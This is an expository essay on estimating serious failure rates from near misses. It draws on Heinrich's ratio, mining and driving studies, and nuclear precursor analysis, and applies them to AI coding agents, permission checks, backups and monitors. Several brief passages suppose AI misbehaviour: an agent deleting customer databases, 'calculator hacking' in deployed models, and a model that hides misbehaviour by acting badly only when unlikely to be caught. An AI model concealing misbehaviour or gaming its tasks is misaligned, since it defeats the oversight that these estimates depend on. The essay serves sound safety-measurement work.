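Developers keep replacing their models, which limits the time available for counting failures. The four OpenAI deployments that Williams and colleagues studied, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all fell between August 2025 and March 2026. If a system performs a million tasks a day and gets a new model every ten weeks, each model performs 70 million tasks. One minor failure per thousand tasks would give 70,000 failures per model, enough for a margin below ±1% if they were independent. If serious failures occurred once per ten million tasks, each model would have about seven,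 and a count of seven has an interval from 2.8 to 14.4. Detecting a 20% fall in the serious failure rate would take 3.5 billion tasks per group, and each group would need nearly ten years and about 50 models.

The developer can discard observations from older models, which leaves very few serious failures, or keep them and estimate an average over systems that may behave differently. For many kinds of failure, keeping them may be reasonable. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during deployments, which makes the comparison less clear. For the categories with the largest variation, the change of model mattered more. Older data also cannot be used to estimate the rate of a new kind of failure, such as calculator hacking, which first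 appeared with GPT-5.1 and so was absent from GPT-5's record.

### Why precision does not carry over to serious failures

Even if a system is stable and its failures are independent, its serious failure rate can be known less precisely than its minor failure rate. Suppose a system has completed ten million tasks with 10,000 minor failures and no serious ones, and that every serious failure starts as a minor one. The developer knows the minor failure rate, one per thousand tasks, to within 2%. To estimate the serious failure rate, the developer also needs the probability that a minor failure escalates. None of the 10,000 did, so the rule of three puts the upper limit for that probability at 3 in 10,000. Multiplying this by the minor failure rate gives an upper limit of 3 serious failures per ten million tasks.

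The developer could have found the same limit without counting minor failures, by applying the rule of three directly to ten million tasks with no serious failure. The 10,000 minor failures improve the estimate only if the developer has other evidence about how often such failures escalate.

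## Whether minor failures predict serious ones

Many safety managers have turned to a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, published in 1931 as evidence that minor failures predict serious ones. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. He also claimed that near misses and major injuries mostly have the same causes. If both claims were true, a factory could estimate its major injuries by counting its near misses, and could prevent major injuries by removing the causes of near misses.

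### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) traces how Heinrich's account of the ratio changed over the four editions of his book. In the first edition, Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause, but he left that sentence out of the later editions. He called the accidents "similar" in the second edition, and in the third he described them as being of the same kind and involving the same person. He gave no reason for the changes, and nobody has found the original records. The fourth edition mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that over 4,500 of them would have to be files on accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept such files.

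Many people who cite the ratio also misread it. Heinrich defined a "major injury" as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, which included almost everything that needed more than first aid. His ratio therefore does not estimate the number of near misses per death. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year confirmed the ratio, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definitions.

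No single ratio could apply to every kind of accident. Manuele points out that a construction worker who falls through an opening on the tenth floor has less than a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

American insurance claims for minor injuries fell faster than claims for serious ones between 1999 and 2003. If the proportions were fixed, both would have fallen at the same rate. Manuele reports that claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims below $2,000, and claims above $50,000 only about a fifth as much. Rising medical costs may have pushed some injuries into a higher bracket, so the real gap could be smaller. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that preventing minor injuries prevents serious ones at the same rate.

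Studies disagree on whether minor and serious events have the same causes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, cite Wright and van der Schaaf, who found consistent causes for events of low and high severity, and Saloniemi and Oksanen, who found distinct causes.

Even if minor and serious failures share causes, the ratio between them can change. Worn tyres can cause both harmless skids and fatal crashes, but a skid is more likely to kill someone at 110 km/h than at 30. If traffic on a road speeds up, the same number of skids will cause more deaths. To estimate a serious failure rate from near misses, an analyst needs to know how likely a failure is to escalate, as well as what causes it.

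### What near misses add to an estimate

A short derivation shows why. Suppose precursors occur independently at a rate of *λ* per task, and each has the same independent probability *q* of escalating into a serious failure. In *N* tasks, let *S* be the number of precursors that escalate and *M* the number that remain near misses or minor failures. The total is a Poisson count with mean *λN*, and each event in it then falls into one group or the other. The probability of *s* serious and *m* other events is therefore

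[*e*^(−*λN*) (*λN*)^(*s*+*m*) / (*s*+*m*)!] × [(*s*+*m*)! / (*s*! *m*!)] × *q*^*s* (1 − *q*)^*m*

The factorials of the total cancel. Splitting *e*^(−*λN*) into *e*^(−*λqN*) and *e*^(−*λ*(1−*q*)*N*), and collecting the terms for each group, gives

[*e*^(−*λqN*) (*λqN*)^*s* / *s*!] × [*e*^(−*λ*(1−*q*)*N*) (*λ*(1−*q*)*N*)^*m* / *m*!]

This is the product of two Poisson probabilities, so *S* and *M* are independent Poisson counts with means *λqN* and *λ*(1−*q*)*N*.

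The serious failure rate is *λq*, and the near-miss rate is *λ*(1−*q*). If *λ* and *q* are both unknown, these rates could be any two positive numbers, so knowing the near-miss rate does not narrow down the serious failure rate. The distribution of *M*, the number of near misses, depends only on the near-miss rate. The best estimate of the serious failure rate is therefore *S*/*N*, the number of serious failures divided by exposure, whether or not near misses were recorded.

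The number of near misses cancels out when the precursor rate and the escalation probability are estimated from the same data and multiplied. Suppose a system has 5 serious failures and 995 near misses in a million tasks. The estimated precursor rate, which counts both, is 1,000 per million, and the estimated escalation probability is 5 in 1,000, so their product is 5 serious failures per million. With 9,995 near misses, the precursor rate would be ten times as high and the escalation probability a tenth as high, so the product would still be 5 per million.

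Near misses help estimate the serious failure rate when the developer knows something about *q*, the share of precursors that become serious failures. If the developer knew from another source, such as rerunning saved situations, that *q* was 0.5%, the 1,000 precursors would give a serious failure rate of 5 per million with a margin of about 6%. The five serious failures alone give an interval from 1.6 to 11.7 per million.

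If the probability *q* that a precursor leads to a serious failure is the same in two systems, the ratio of their serious failure rates equals the ratio of their precursor rates.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose version A of an assistant has 400 precursors and version B has 320 in the same number of tasks. The ratio of B to A is 0.80, and its logarithm has a standard error of √(1/400 + 1/320) = 0.075, so the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.69 to 0.93. If the escalation probability is the same in both versions, B's serious failure rate is about 20% lower than A's, and the developer can be fairly confident that the rate has fallen.

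If *q* is 50% higher in B than in A, however, B's serious failure rate is 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.2 times A's. The interval doesn't account for this, because it reflects only the chance variation in the two counts. Even a 25% increase in *q* would cancel the improvement.

An increase of 50% can occur without any single kind of failure becoming more dangerous. In the table below, 2% of the dangerous precursors escalate in both versions, and the harmless ones never do. The update removed a third of the harmless precursors and made the dangerous ones slightly more common.

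| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless precursors | 300 | 200 |
| Dangerous precursors, 2% of which escalate | 100 | 120 |
| All precursors | 400 | 320 |
| Average escalation probability | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Expected serious failures | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A developer who counted the two kinds separately would see the problem. Serious failures would be a poor check because there would be too few to distinguish an expected count of 2.0 from one of 2.4. Detecting a 20% rise with 80% power would take about 430 expected serious failures from version A, or 86,000 precursors at this rate.

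### Incidents and deaths in mines

The derivation also helps to interpret studies that compare many sites. If the escalation probability is similar everywhere but some sites have more precursors per hour of work, sites with many near misses will also have more serious accidents. The same pattern appears if the sites differ only in size, so a correlation between minor and serious events is evidence of a useful link only if the researcher has accounted for exposure.

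Yorio and Moore studied 27,446 American mines. For each year from 2000 to 2012, they tested whether the number of incidents at a mine predicted a death there the following year. Every kind of incident predicted deaths when they didn't adjust for the mine's size. Most of the effect disappeared when they added hours worked and the other kinds of incident to the model.

| One additional incident of this kind | Odds of a death next year, unadjusted | Adjusted for hours and other incidents |
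|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable incident without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Grouping the mines by the total number of days injured miners lost gave a similar result. Mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that had none. Adjusting for hours worked reduced the factor to 2.7. Mines with 1 to 16 lost days showed no detectable increase.

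Incidents without injury predicted deaths while minor injuries did not, probably because mines have to report only certain kinds of near miss. The regulator's list includes roof falls, explosions, fires and failures of hoisting equipment, all of which can easily kill. A cut hand counts as an injury but may have little in common with the accidents that kill miners. Manuele is critical of Heinrich but accepts that frequent accidents may help to predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later paper on the same mining databases, also concludes, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the following year.

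### The 100-Car study

Traffic researchers have examined near misses in more detail, because cameras can record the seconds before each one. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded about a year of ordinary driving in 100 cars in the Washington, D.C., area, using cameras, radar and motion sensors. Software flagged events such as hard braking and swerving, and trained reviewers watched the video. They found 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes. A *crash* was any contact that measurably transferred energy, and a *near-crash* was any situation that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the limits of the vehicle, to avoid a crash.

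Sixty-nine crashes are too few to study most causes of crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, therefore asked whether researchers could add the near-crashes. They proposed two principles for a valid substitute, or *surrogate*:

1. Surrogates and crashes have the same or similar causal mechanisms.
2. The frequencies of surrogates and crashes are strongly associated under different conditions.

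They could not test the first principle directly, so they compared the circumstances of crashes and near-crashes. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors, such as distraction or bad weather, and near-crashes had 2.14. Their triggers differed more. A slower vehicle ahead, moving at a constant speed, led to 155 near-crashes and no crashes, while losing control through excessive speed led to five crashes and only two near-crashes.

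The ideal case for the second principle is a constant ratio of crashes to near-crashes. Guo and colleagues tested whether this ratio varied with seven characteristics of drivers and driving conditions. The differences by gender, age, lighting and weather were small enough to be due to chance, but those by traffic density, road alignment and road surface were not. There were 8 crashes per 100 near-crashes on dry roads and 13 per 100 on wet roads. On snow, there were 4 crashes and 4 near-crashes. The ratio was also higher on curves than on straight, level roads. Guo and colleagues suggest that poor conditions leave less room for a driver's mistakes.

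The ratio varied even more between types of conflict. The table's last column shows crashes as a share of both kinds of event combined, which corresponds to the escalation probability.

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Share that were crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 1% |
| Vehicle in front | 15 | 380 | 4% |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 15% |
| No other vehicle, such as running off the road | 24 | 48 | 33% |
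| Object in the road | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| All types | 69 | 761 | 8% |

Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe the relationship between crashes and near-crashes as strong, partly because the two counts were almost perfectly correlated across some sets of conditions. For road surface, *R*² (the share of the variation in one count that a straight line through the other explains) was 0.99. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts were highest on dry roads, where people do most of their driving, and that one point largely determines the line. The correlation was nearly perfect even though the ratio between the two counts was about 13 times as high on snow as on dry roads.

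The comparison of individual drivers has a similar weakness. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% increase in a driver's expected number of crashes. The model did not include the distance driven, so some of the increase may be because people who drive more have more near-crashes and more crashes.

### Adding near-crashes to crashes

Guo and colleagues then measured how pooling the two kinds of event changes estimates of risk. They used the *odds ratio*, which compares how common a factor was before crashes with how common it was in about 17,000 randomly chosen clips of normal driving. An odds ratio of 3 for drowsiness would mean, roughly, that drowsy drivers are three times as likely to crash.

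They proved that if the ratio of crashes to near-crashes is the same with and without the factor, pooling the two leaves the expected odds ratio unchanged and narrows its interval. Near misses help in this case because *q* is the same on both sides of the comparison. In the real data, the intervals became much narrower, but every odds ratio fell.

| Factor | Odds ratio, crashes only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, pooled (95% interval) |
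|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Distraction by a complex task | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Road surface not dry | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| Driving outside daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

The size of each fall reflects a difference in the share of events that were crashes. Among events with a drowsy driver, 14 of 111 (12.6%) were crashes, compared with 55 of 719 (7.6%) among the others. Drowsiness therefore appears to raise the escalation probability by a factor of 1.65, and it follows algebraically that pooling understates the odds ratio from crashes alone by the same factor. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since only five of the crashes involved a complex distracting task.

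Guo and colleagues conclude that estimates from pooled crashes and near-crashes are conservative, so that a factor that looks dangerous in the pooled data is at least that dangerous. This was true of the five factors they examined, all of which raised the share of events that became crashes. It would not be true of a factor that lowered the share, as denser traffic appears to do, so a researcher can't assume in advance that pooled estimates are conservative. Free-flowing traffic had 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes, while denser but stable traffic had 7 crashes and 191 near-crashes. Crashes alone would make the denser traffic look about four times safer, relative to free-flowing traffic, than the pooled data would.

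Only 12 of the study's 69 crashes appeared in police reports, and only 5 caused an injury or set off an airbag. More than half were light contacts or tyre strikes. The study therefore mostly tests whether near-crashes can stand in for minor crashes. It had far too few severe crashes to show whether near-crashes or minor crashes predict them.

### Drivers who do not react

Guo and colleagues found that crashes and near-crashes differed most in how drivers responded. Drivers reacted to the danger in 95% of near-crashes (723 of the 760 for which this was recorded) but in only 66% of crashes (45 of 68). When the danger was the vehicle in front, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes.

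Part of this difference comes from the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues regard the factors that create the dangerous situation as the causes, and think the driver's reaction only determines the outcome. They therefore don't treat the difference as evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causes.

Knipling rejects this distinction in *Naturalistic Driving Events*. In a standard classification of driver errors, three of the four main categories are missing or faulty reactions: being asleep or otherwise incapacitated, failing to notice a danger, and responding badly to it. These three made up 65% of the known driver errors in a large federal study of serious truck crashes.

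Whether a failure to react counts as a cause matters little for estimating rates. Anything that makes drivers less likely to react will turn near-crashes into crashes, so crashes may rise while near-crashes fall. In Knipling's comparison of truck data, the truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of one set of 915 recorded events, mostly near misses, but in 43.8% of serious crashes. A sleeping truck driver was the immediate cause of one of the 915 events and of 3.8% of the serious crashes.

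Knipling cites another study in which the risk of a recorded event was 1.9 times as high when truck drivers were *less* tired. Alert drivers probably brake and swerve more, and they also do more of their driving in busy traffic. A haulage company that used these events to choose working hours could conclude that tired drivers are safer.

Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, applied extreme value statistics to the 100-Car data and also found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the driver hit the vehicle ahead and near-crashes in which the driver almost did. They attributed the discrepancy as much to the crashes as to the near-crashes, and concluded that these particular crashes had little relevance for improving safety.

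The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Behavior based predictive safety analytics pilot study* found that drivers' scores for sensation seeking and for traffic violations had correlations of around 0.2 with near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. We should expect some of that gap even if near-crashes and crashes have identical causes, because most drivers have no crashes during a study, and counts that sparse weaken any correlation.

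The newest evidence is more favourable. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a much larger driving study and compared them with crashes at four levels of severity. It concluded that near-crashes can inform models of high- and moderate-severity events, but recommended more work to make them a valid surrogate for extreme crashes. Sorting near misses by severity is a sensible way to avoid the problem in the example of versions A and B, where a fall in harmless precursors hid a rise in dangerous ones.

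### Hard braking and dangerous roads

Knipling accepts near misses for narrower purposes, such as using hard braking to study collisions with the vehicle ahead. Near misses can similarly be used to look for dangerous stretches of road. Dozza (2020), in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes*, tried this with bicycles in Gothenburg. Four of 30 near-crashes (13%) occurred in a small area where a cyclist had crashed, compared with 8 of 77 randomly chosen moments of normal cycling (10%). The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily explain it.

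*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking events from cars that used Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as reported crashes did, so it could help to assess roads that have no crash data. In both states, segments with more hard braking per vehicle mile also had more crashes per vehicle mile, in a model that adjusted for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps.

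The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. If every hard-braking event had the same chance of becoming a crash, the coefficient would be 1, and doubling the braking rate would double the crash rate.

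Measurement problems probably explain part of the shortfall. The braking data came from a recent month and the crashes from several earlier years, and noise in the braking rate would pull the coefficient towards zero. Adjusting for ramps and road types also removes some real differences in danger. But neither state's figures support a constant escalation probability, and a conversion factor estimated in Virginia would be badly wrong in California.

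One stretch of freeway near San Francisco, where two busy roads merge, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking on Californian freeways. The hard-braking rate was a correct sign that the stretch was dangerous, but the California coefficient would predict only about 9% more crashes there than on a similar segment with average braking. The braking data are more useful for deciding which roads to inspect than for estimating how many crashes will happen on them.

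### Escalation in AI systems

The best argument for a stable escalation probability in AI systems is that one fault can cause both minor and serious failures. Suppose a coding agent sometimes treats a live server as a test copy. The same error might lead it to delete a temporary folder in one task and a customer database in another, so the harm depends on where it was working. If an update makes the error half as frequent and customers keep giving the agent the same kinds of work, both types of deletion should fall by about half. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used similar reasoning when they described deleted files as precursors of worse failures.

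AI developers can also make more controlled comparisons than traffic researchers, who can't send two drivers through exactly the same junction at the same moment. A developer can run two versions of an agent on the same saved tasks, with the same permissions and safeguards. If the escalation probability differs between the versions, the cause must be their behavior.

The harm an agent's mistakes can cause depends on its surroundings, which change in real use. An agent that can only edit files on a test server can do little damage, however often it issues a wrong command. Suppose a company raises the share of tasks in which its agent works on live databases from 1% to 2%. If the agent makes mistakes equally often in all tasks, the number of precursors will stay the same, but the number that can destroy customer data will double.

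Giving an AI system more autonomy can make its near-miss count misleading. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 harmful commands a month, and employees who approve each command stop 950 of them. The company logs 950 near misses and 50 failures. If it then lets the agent run unattended, near misses fall to zero and failures rise to 1,000. A manager who looked only at blocked commands would think the agent had become much safer. The drivers who failed to react are a similar case, since losing the last safeguard turns near misses into accidents.

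Greater capability could raise or lower the escalation probability. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes overall, but if the ones that disappear are mostly those a reviewer would have caught, a larger share of the rest will cause harm. This would be a real example of the change from A to B. But a more capable agent might also detect that it has deleted the wrong folder and restore it from a backup, which would lower the escalation probability. A narrow fix for a common precursor, such as file deletions, can also stop minor failures from predicting serious ones.

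A model might deliberately conceal its misbehavior, which would be more troubling. If it misbehaved only when it was unlikely to be caught, its logs would contain few minor failures, and the low count would be weak evidence of safety.

The probability that a minor failure escalates into a serious one is most likely to stay the same between two versions of a system released close together, with the same permissions and human oversight. It is much less likely to be the same for a chatbot and the autonomous agent that replaces it a year later, or for human drivers and a self-driving fleet, which may have different proportions of minor and severe crashes. Developers can partly account for such differences by recording, for each minor failure or near miss, what the agent had access to and whether anyone was supervising it. They can then compare versions within groups of similar tasks, such as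 unsupervised tasks with access to live data. The groups that matter most for serious failures may be small, so comparisons within them will be less precise than comparisons of total counts.

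## Estimating serious failures from near misses

Near misses improve an estimate of the serious failure rate only when the escalation probability, the chance that a near miss becomes a serious failure, comes from another source. The two main ways to get it are precursor analysis and extreme value methods. Precursor analysis, which engineers developed for nuclear power, calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Extreme value methods measure how close each event came to a serious failure and extrapolate from the closest ones to events worse than any observed so far.

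### Multiplying through the safeguards

Suppose a coding agent issues 200 destructive commands in ten million tasks. A permission check blocks most of them, but 5% get through, which leaves 10. The company can usually restore the deleted data from a backup, but 10% of the time it can't. If a serious failure means the permanent loss of customer data, the expected number is

200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1

per ten million tasks. The escalation probability is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

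Each factor is much easier to measure than the product. The company could send 1,000 destructive test commands to the permission check and see 50 get through, then try to restore data in 100 drills and see 10 fail. When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add:

1/200 + 0.95/50 + 0.90/10 = 0.114

The standard error of the estimate's logarithm is √0.114, or 0.34, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.9 losses. If the company had based its estimate only on a single observed loss in its ten million tasks, the interval would run from 0.03 to 5.6. Most of the uncertainty comes from the restore drills, so running more drills would narrow the interval far more than counting more commands.

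*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) applies the same idea to AI in general. It defines the expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. If harm is certain once a system carries out a faulty output, the second factor is the probability that nothing stops the output, which a company can estimate by measuring how often people or software stop bad outputs. In the example, however, assuming that harm is certain would ignore the backups and overstate the losses tenfold.

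Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They assume a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and conclude that the update had a 98% chance of failing. One loss can't support that figure, because their formula describes the average loss over many updates, and a firm whose updates fail 1% of the time could lose just as much from a single failure.

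### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this method of multiplying through safeguards since 1979 to estimate the risk of damage to a reactor core. A review committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts assess two kinds of event. If something disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance and any equipment faults. If a safety system was out of order but nothing disturbed the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event normally counts as a precursor only if this probability or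 increase is at least one in a million, and it is a "significant" precursor if the figure is at least one in a thousand.

The calculation uses an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with the disturbance and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. At the Catawba plant in 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant lost outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a faulty breaker kept one of them from supplying its equipment for almost two and a half hours. The analysts took these failures as given and estimated a 2 × 10⁻³ chance, or one in 500, that enough of the other safeguards would fail too.

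Faults without any disturbance also matter for AI systems. If the coding agent performs a million tasks a week, about one destructive command gets past the permission check each week. If the backups then silently stop working for three weeks, the company should expect three permanent losses in that time instead of 0.3. The increase of 2.7 is larger than the expected loss from ten normal weeks, but a log of blocked commands would not show it.

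Most reported events turn out to be harmless. Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 described precursors. An inspection finding identified a tenth precursor.

The early results show why the conditional probabilities matter as much as the counts. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 × 10⁻³ core damage accidents per reactor-year, or one in about 430 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 they identified 58 precursors, more per calendar year than in the earlier period, but the estimate fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems,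 extra protective features and weaker links between failures. Part of it is probably also because the earlier period included the Three Mile Island accident and the later period had no accident.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reassessed the first estimate in 1982 and concluded that it was thirty times too high, according to the NRC (1983). Part of the difference arose because the institute allowed for repairs and changes that plants made after past accidents, so its figure was closer to a forecast than to an average for the 1970s. The institute also included reactor operation up to 1982 but left out precursors from the added years, which lowers the estimate even if reactors had not become safer.

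### Adding up the precursors

To turn individual precursors into a rate, analysts can add their conditional probabilities and divide by exposure:

estimated rate = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *T*

Here *q*₁ is the probability that the first observed precursor would lead to core damage, and *T* is the number of reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the sum should on average be close to the expected number of accidents, because common kinds of precursor enter it more often than rare ones.

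This works only if analysts calculate every probability from the same starting point. In the coding example, they could give each of the 200 commands a probability of 0.5%, for a total of 1. They could also give 10% to each of the 10 commands that passed the permission check and 0% to the 190 that were blocked, which also totals 1. If they gave 10% to each command that passed and 0.5% to each one that was blocked, they would count the same risk twice and get a total of 1.95.

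Actual accidents cause a similar problem. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, although a stuck valve could have closed and prevented the damage. Suppose one of the 200 commands permanently destroys data. If the company scores it as 1 and the other 199 as 0.5% each, the total is again almost 2.

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to the simple sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three of them on American data from 1990 to 1993. The comparison can show how far the methods disagree, but not which is closest to the truth, because nobody knows the true rate of core damage. Vicki Bier, an industrial engineer at the University of Wisconsin, had written about the general problem in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data* (1993). In *The performance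 of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) tested several of the methods by simulation, where the researcher chooses the true rate and can measure how far each estimate misses it. The methods may still rank differently on real accidents if those accidents do not follow the simulated model.

Bayesian methods can also use the fact that precursors have not led to accidents. *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984) updated an earlier risk study's estimates using the number of precursors and the absence of a core melt. Under reasonable assumptions, the estimated probability of a melt fell by a factor of 2 to 4.

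The coding company could do the same. Suppose it initially believes the escalation probability is around 0.5%, and gives this belief about as much weight as evidence of one loss in 200 earlier commands. After 200 more commands without a loss, the estimate becomes one in 400, or 0.25%. The answer still depends heavily on the initial belief. If the company had given it ten times as much weight, the same 200 commands would have lowered the estimate only to about 0.45%.

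A *hierarchical* Bayesian model combines data from several sources, such as different oil rigs. It lets each source have its own rate and assumes the rates come from a common distribution. Quigley and colleagues used a similar structure for train derailments, but they estimated the common distribution first and then treated it as known. A fully hierarchical model also includes uncertainty about that distribution.

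Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, demonstrated such a model on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the 2010 explosion and oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They found that the model was more sensitive to changes in the precursor data than a conventional Bayesian model and could represent differences between data sources. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the precursors predict accidents. A case study of one disaster also can't show whether the estimated frequency was accurate.

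### When safeguards fail together

The estimate of one permanent loss assumes that the backup is no more likely to fail when the permission check has failed. This assumption is often wrong. For example, if an employee creates a new project and forgets to register it with the company's security tools, the permission check won't protect it and the backup software won't copy it.

If the backup fails half the time once a command has passed the check, the expected number of permanent losses is

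200 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 5

instead of 1. The company might not notice the difference if it tested the two safeguards separately. In both halves of the table below, the permission check lets through 5% of commands, and the backup would fail for 10%.

| | Backup works | Backup fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent safeguards** | | | |
| Check blocks the command | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| Check lets it through | 9 | 1 | 10 |
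| **Dependent safeguards** | | | |
| Check blocks the command | 175 | 15 | 190 |
| Check lets it through | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Separate tests establish only that the number of permanent losses is between 0 and 10. It would be 0 if the backup always worked when the check failed, and 10 if it never did. The interval from 0.5 to 1.9 doesn't include any of this uncertainty.

Adding a duplicate safeguard may help less than the company expects. Engineers call it a *common cause failure* when one cause disables several components at once. Such failures are rare, and Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, used simulated data to compare ways of estimating their probability from few observations. One of these, the beta-factor method, assumes that a fixed share *β* of a component's failures also disables its duplicate. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of harmful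 commands, and 10% of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share. The probability that both miss a command is about

0.10 × 0.01 + (0.90 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.11%

which is eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give. Two monitors that use the same language model could easily share more than 10% of their mistakes.

Precursors can help to detect dependence because they show which safeguards have failed together. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) describes them as a rich source of such information. It also notes that a safety system's failure probability in normal conditions generally differs from its probability during an accident, although the two are almost certainly correlated. It models this correlation with a *copula*, a mathematical function that joins separate probability distributions and specifies how strongly they depend on each other. Similarly,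 a restore drill in normal conditions provides some evidence about how reliable the backups are, but it may not reproduce the conditions after an agent has deleted the wrong data.

The NRC also looks for safety systems that were out of service at the same time. In one of its examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers discover that it could not have worked at any point that month. The other generator was down for maintenance for five days of the same month. Those five days were much more dangerous than the two outages would have been separately.

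The coding company should therefore test the backup on commands that have already passed the permission check. The 10 in its log are too few for a precise estimate. If 5 of them were unrecoverable, the 95% interval for the backup's failure probability would run from 19% to 81%. To collect 100 such cases, the company would have to send about 2,000 test commands through the check.

### Accidents missing from the model

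Precursor analysis also requires a model of how accidents happen. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the American precursors of non-negligible significance from 2000 to 2010. Analysts can create a new model after an event occurs, but they may not think of an accident that has had no recognisable precursor. The problem is probably worse for AI agents, which can combine tools in ways their developers did not expect.

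A few events can also dominate the total risk. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 and attributed about 65% of their total risk to two of them. By the formula for the effective number of independent events, the 74 precursors give no more precision than about five equally important ones would. Another severe event, or a revised probability for one of the two, could change the estimate considerably.

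The results are hard to check against real accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with an interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Their precursor analysis suggests that the recent American rate is below 10⁻⁴ and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵. The figures are compatible, since the worldwide record includes Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, but the American record is too short to confirm the lower rate. Even 4,000 reactor-years without an accident would only put the upper limit at 7.5 × 10⁻⁴.

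Changes in method also make trends hard to interpret. Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to determine overall trends in risk, because its models and selection rules changed so much over the years. An AI developer that improves its method of estimating safeguard failure each year would have to recalculate earlier years' estimates with the latest method before comparing years.

### Measuring how close events came

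Extreme value methods use a continuous measure of how close each event came to a serious failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. An analyst fits a curve to the most extreme values and extends it to the point where a crash would occur. The analyst doesn't need a list of safeguards to do this.

*Use of crash surrogates and exceedance statistics to estimate road safety* (2012) applies this approach to cars that leave the road, using a Pareto distribution to estimate the probability of a subsequent collision. In the simplest version of this distribution, the number of cases falls by the same factor each time the distance doubles.

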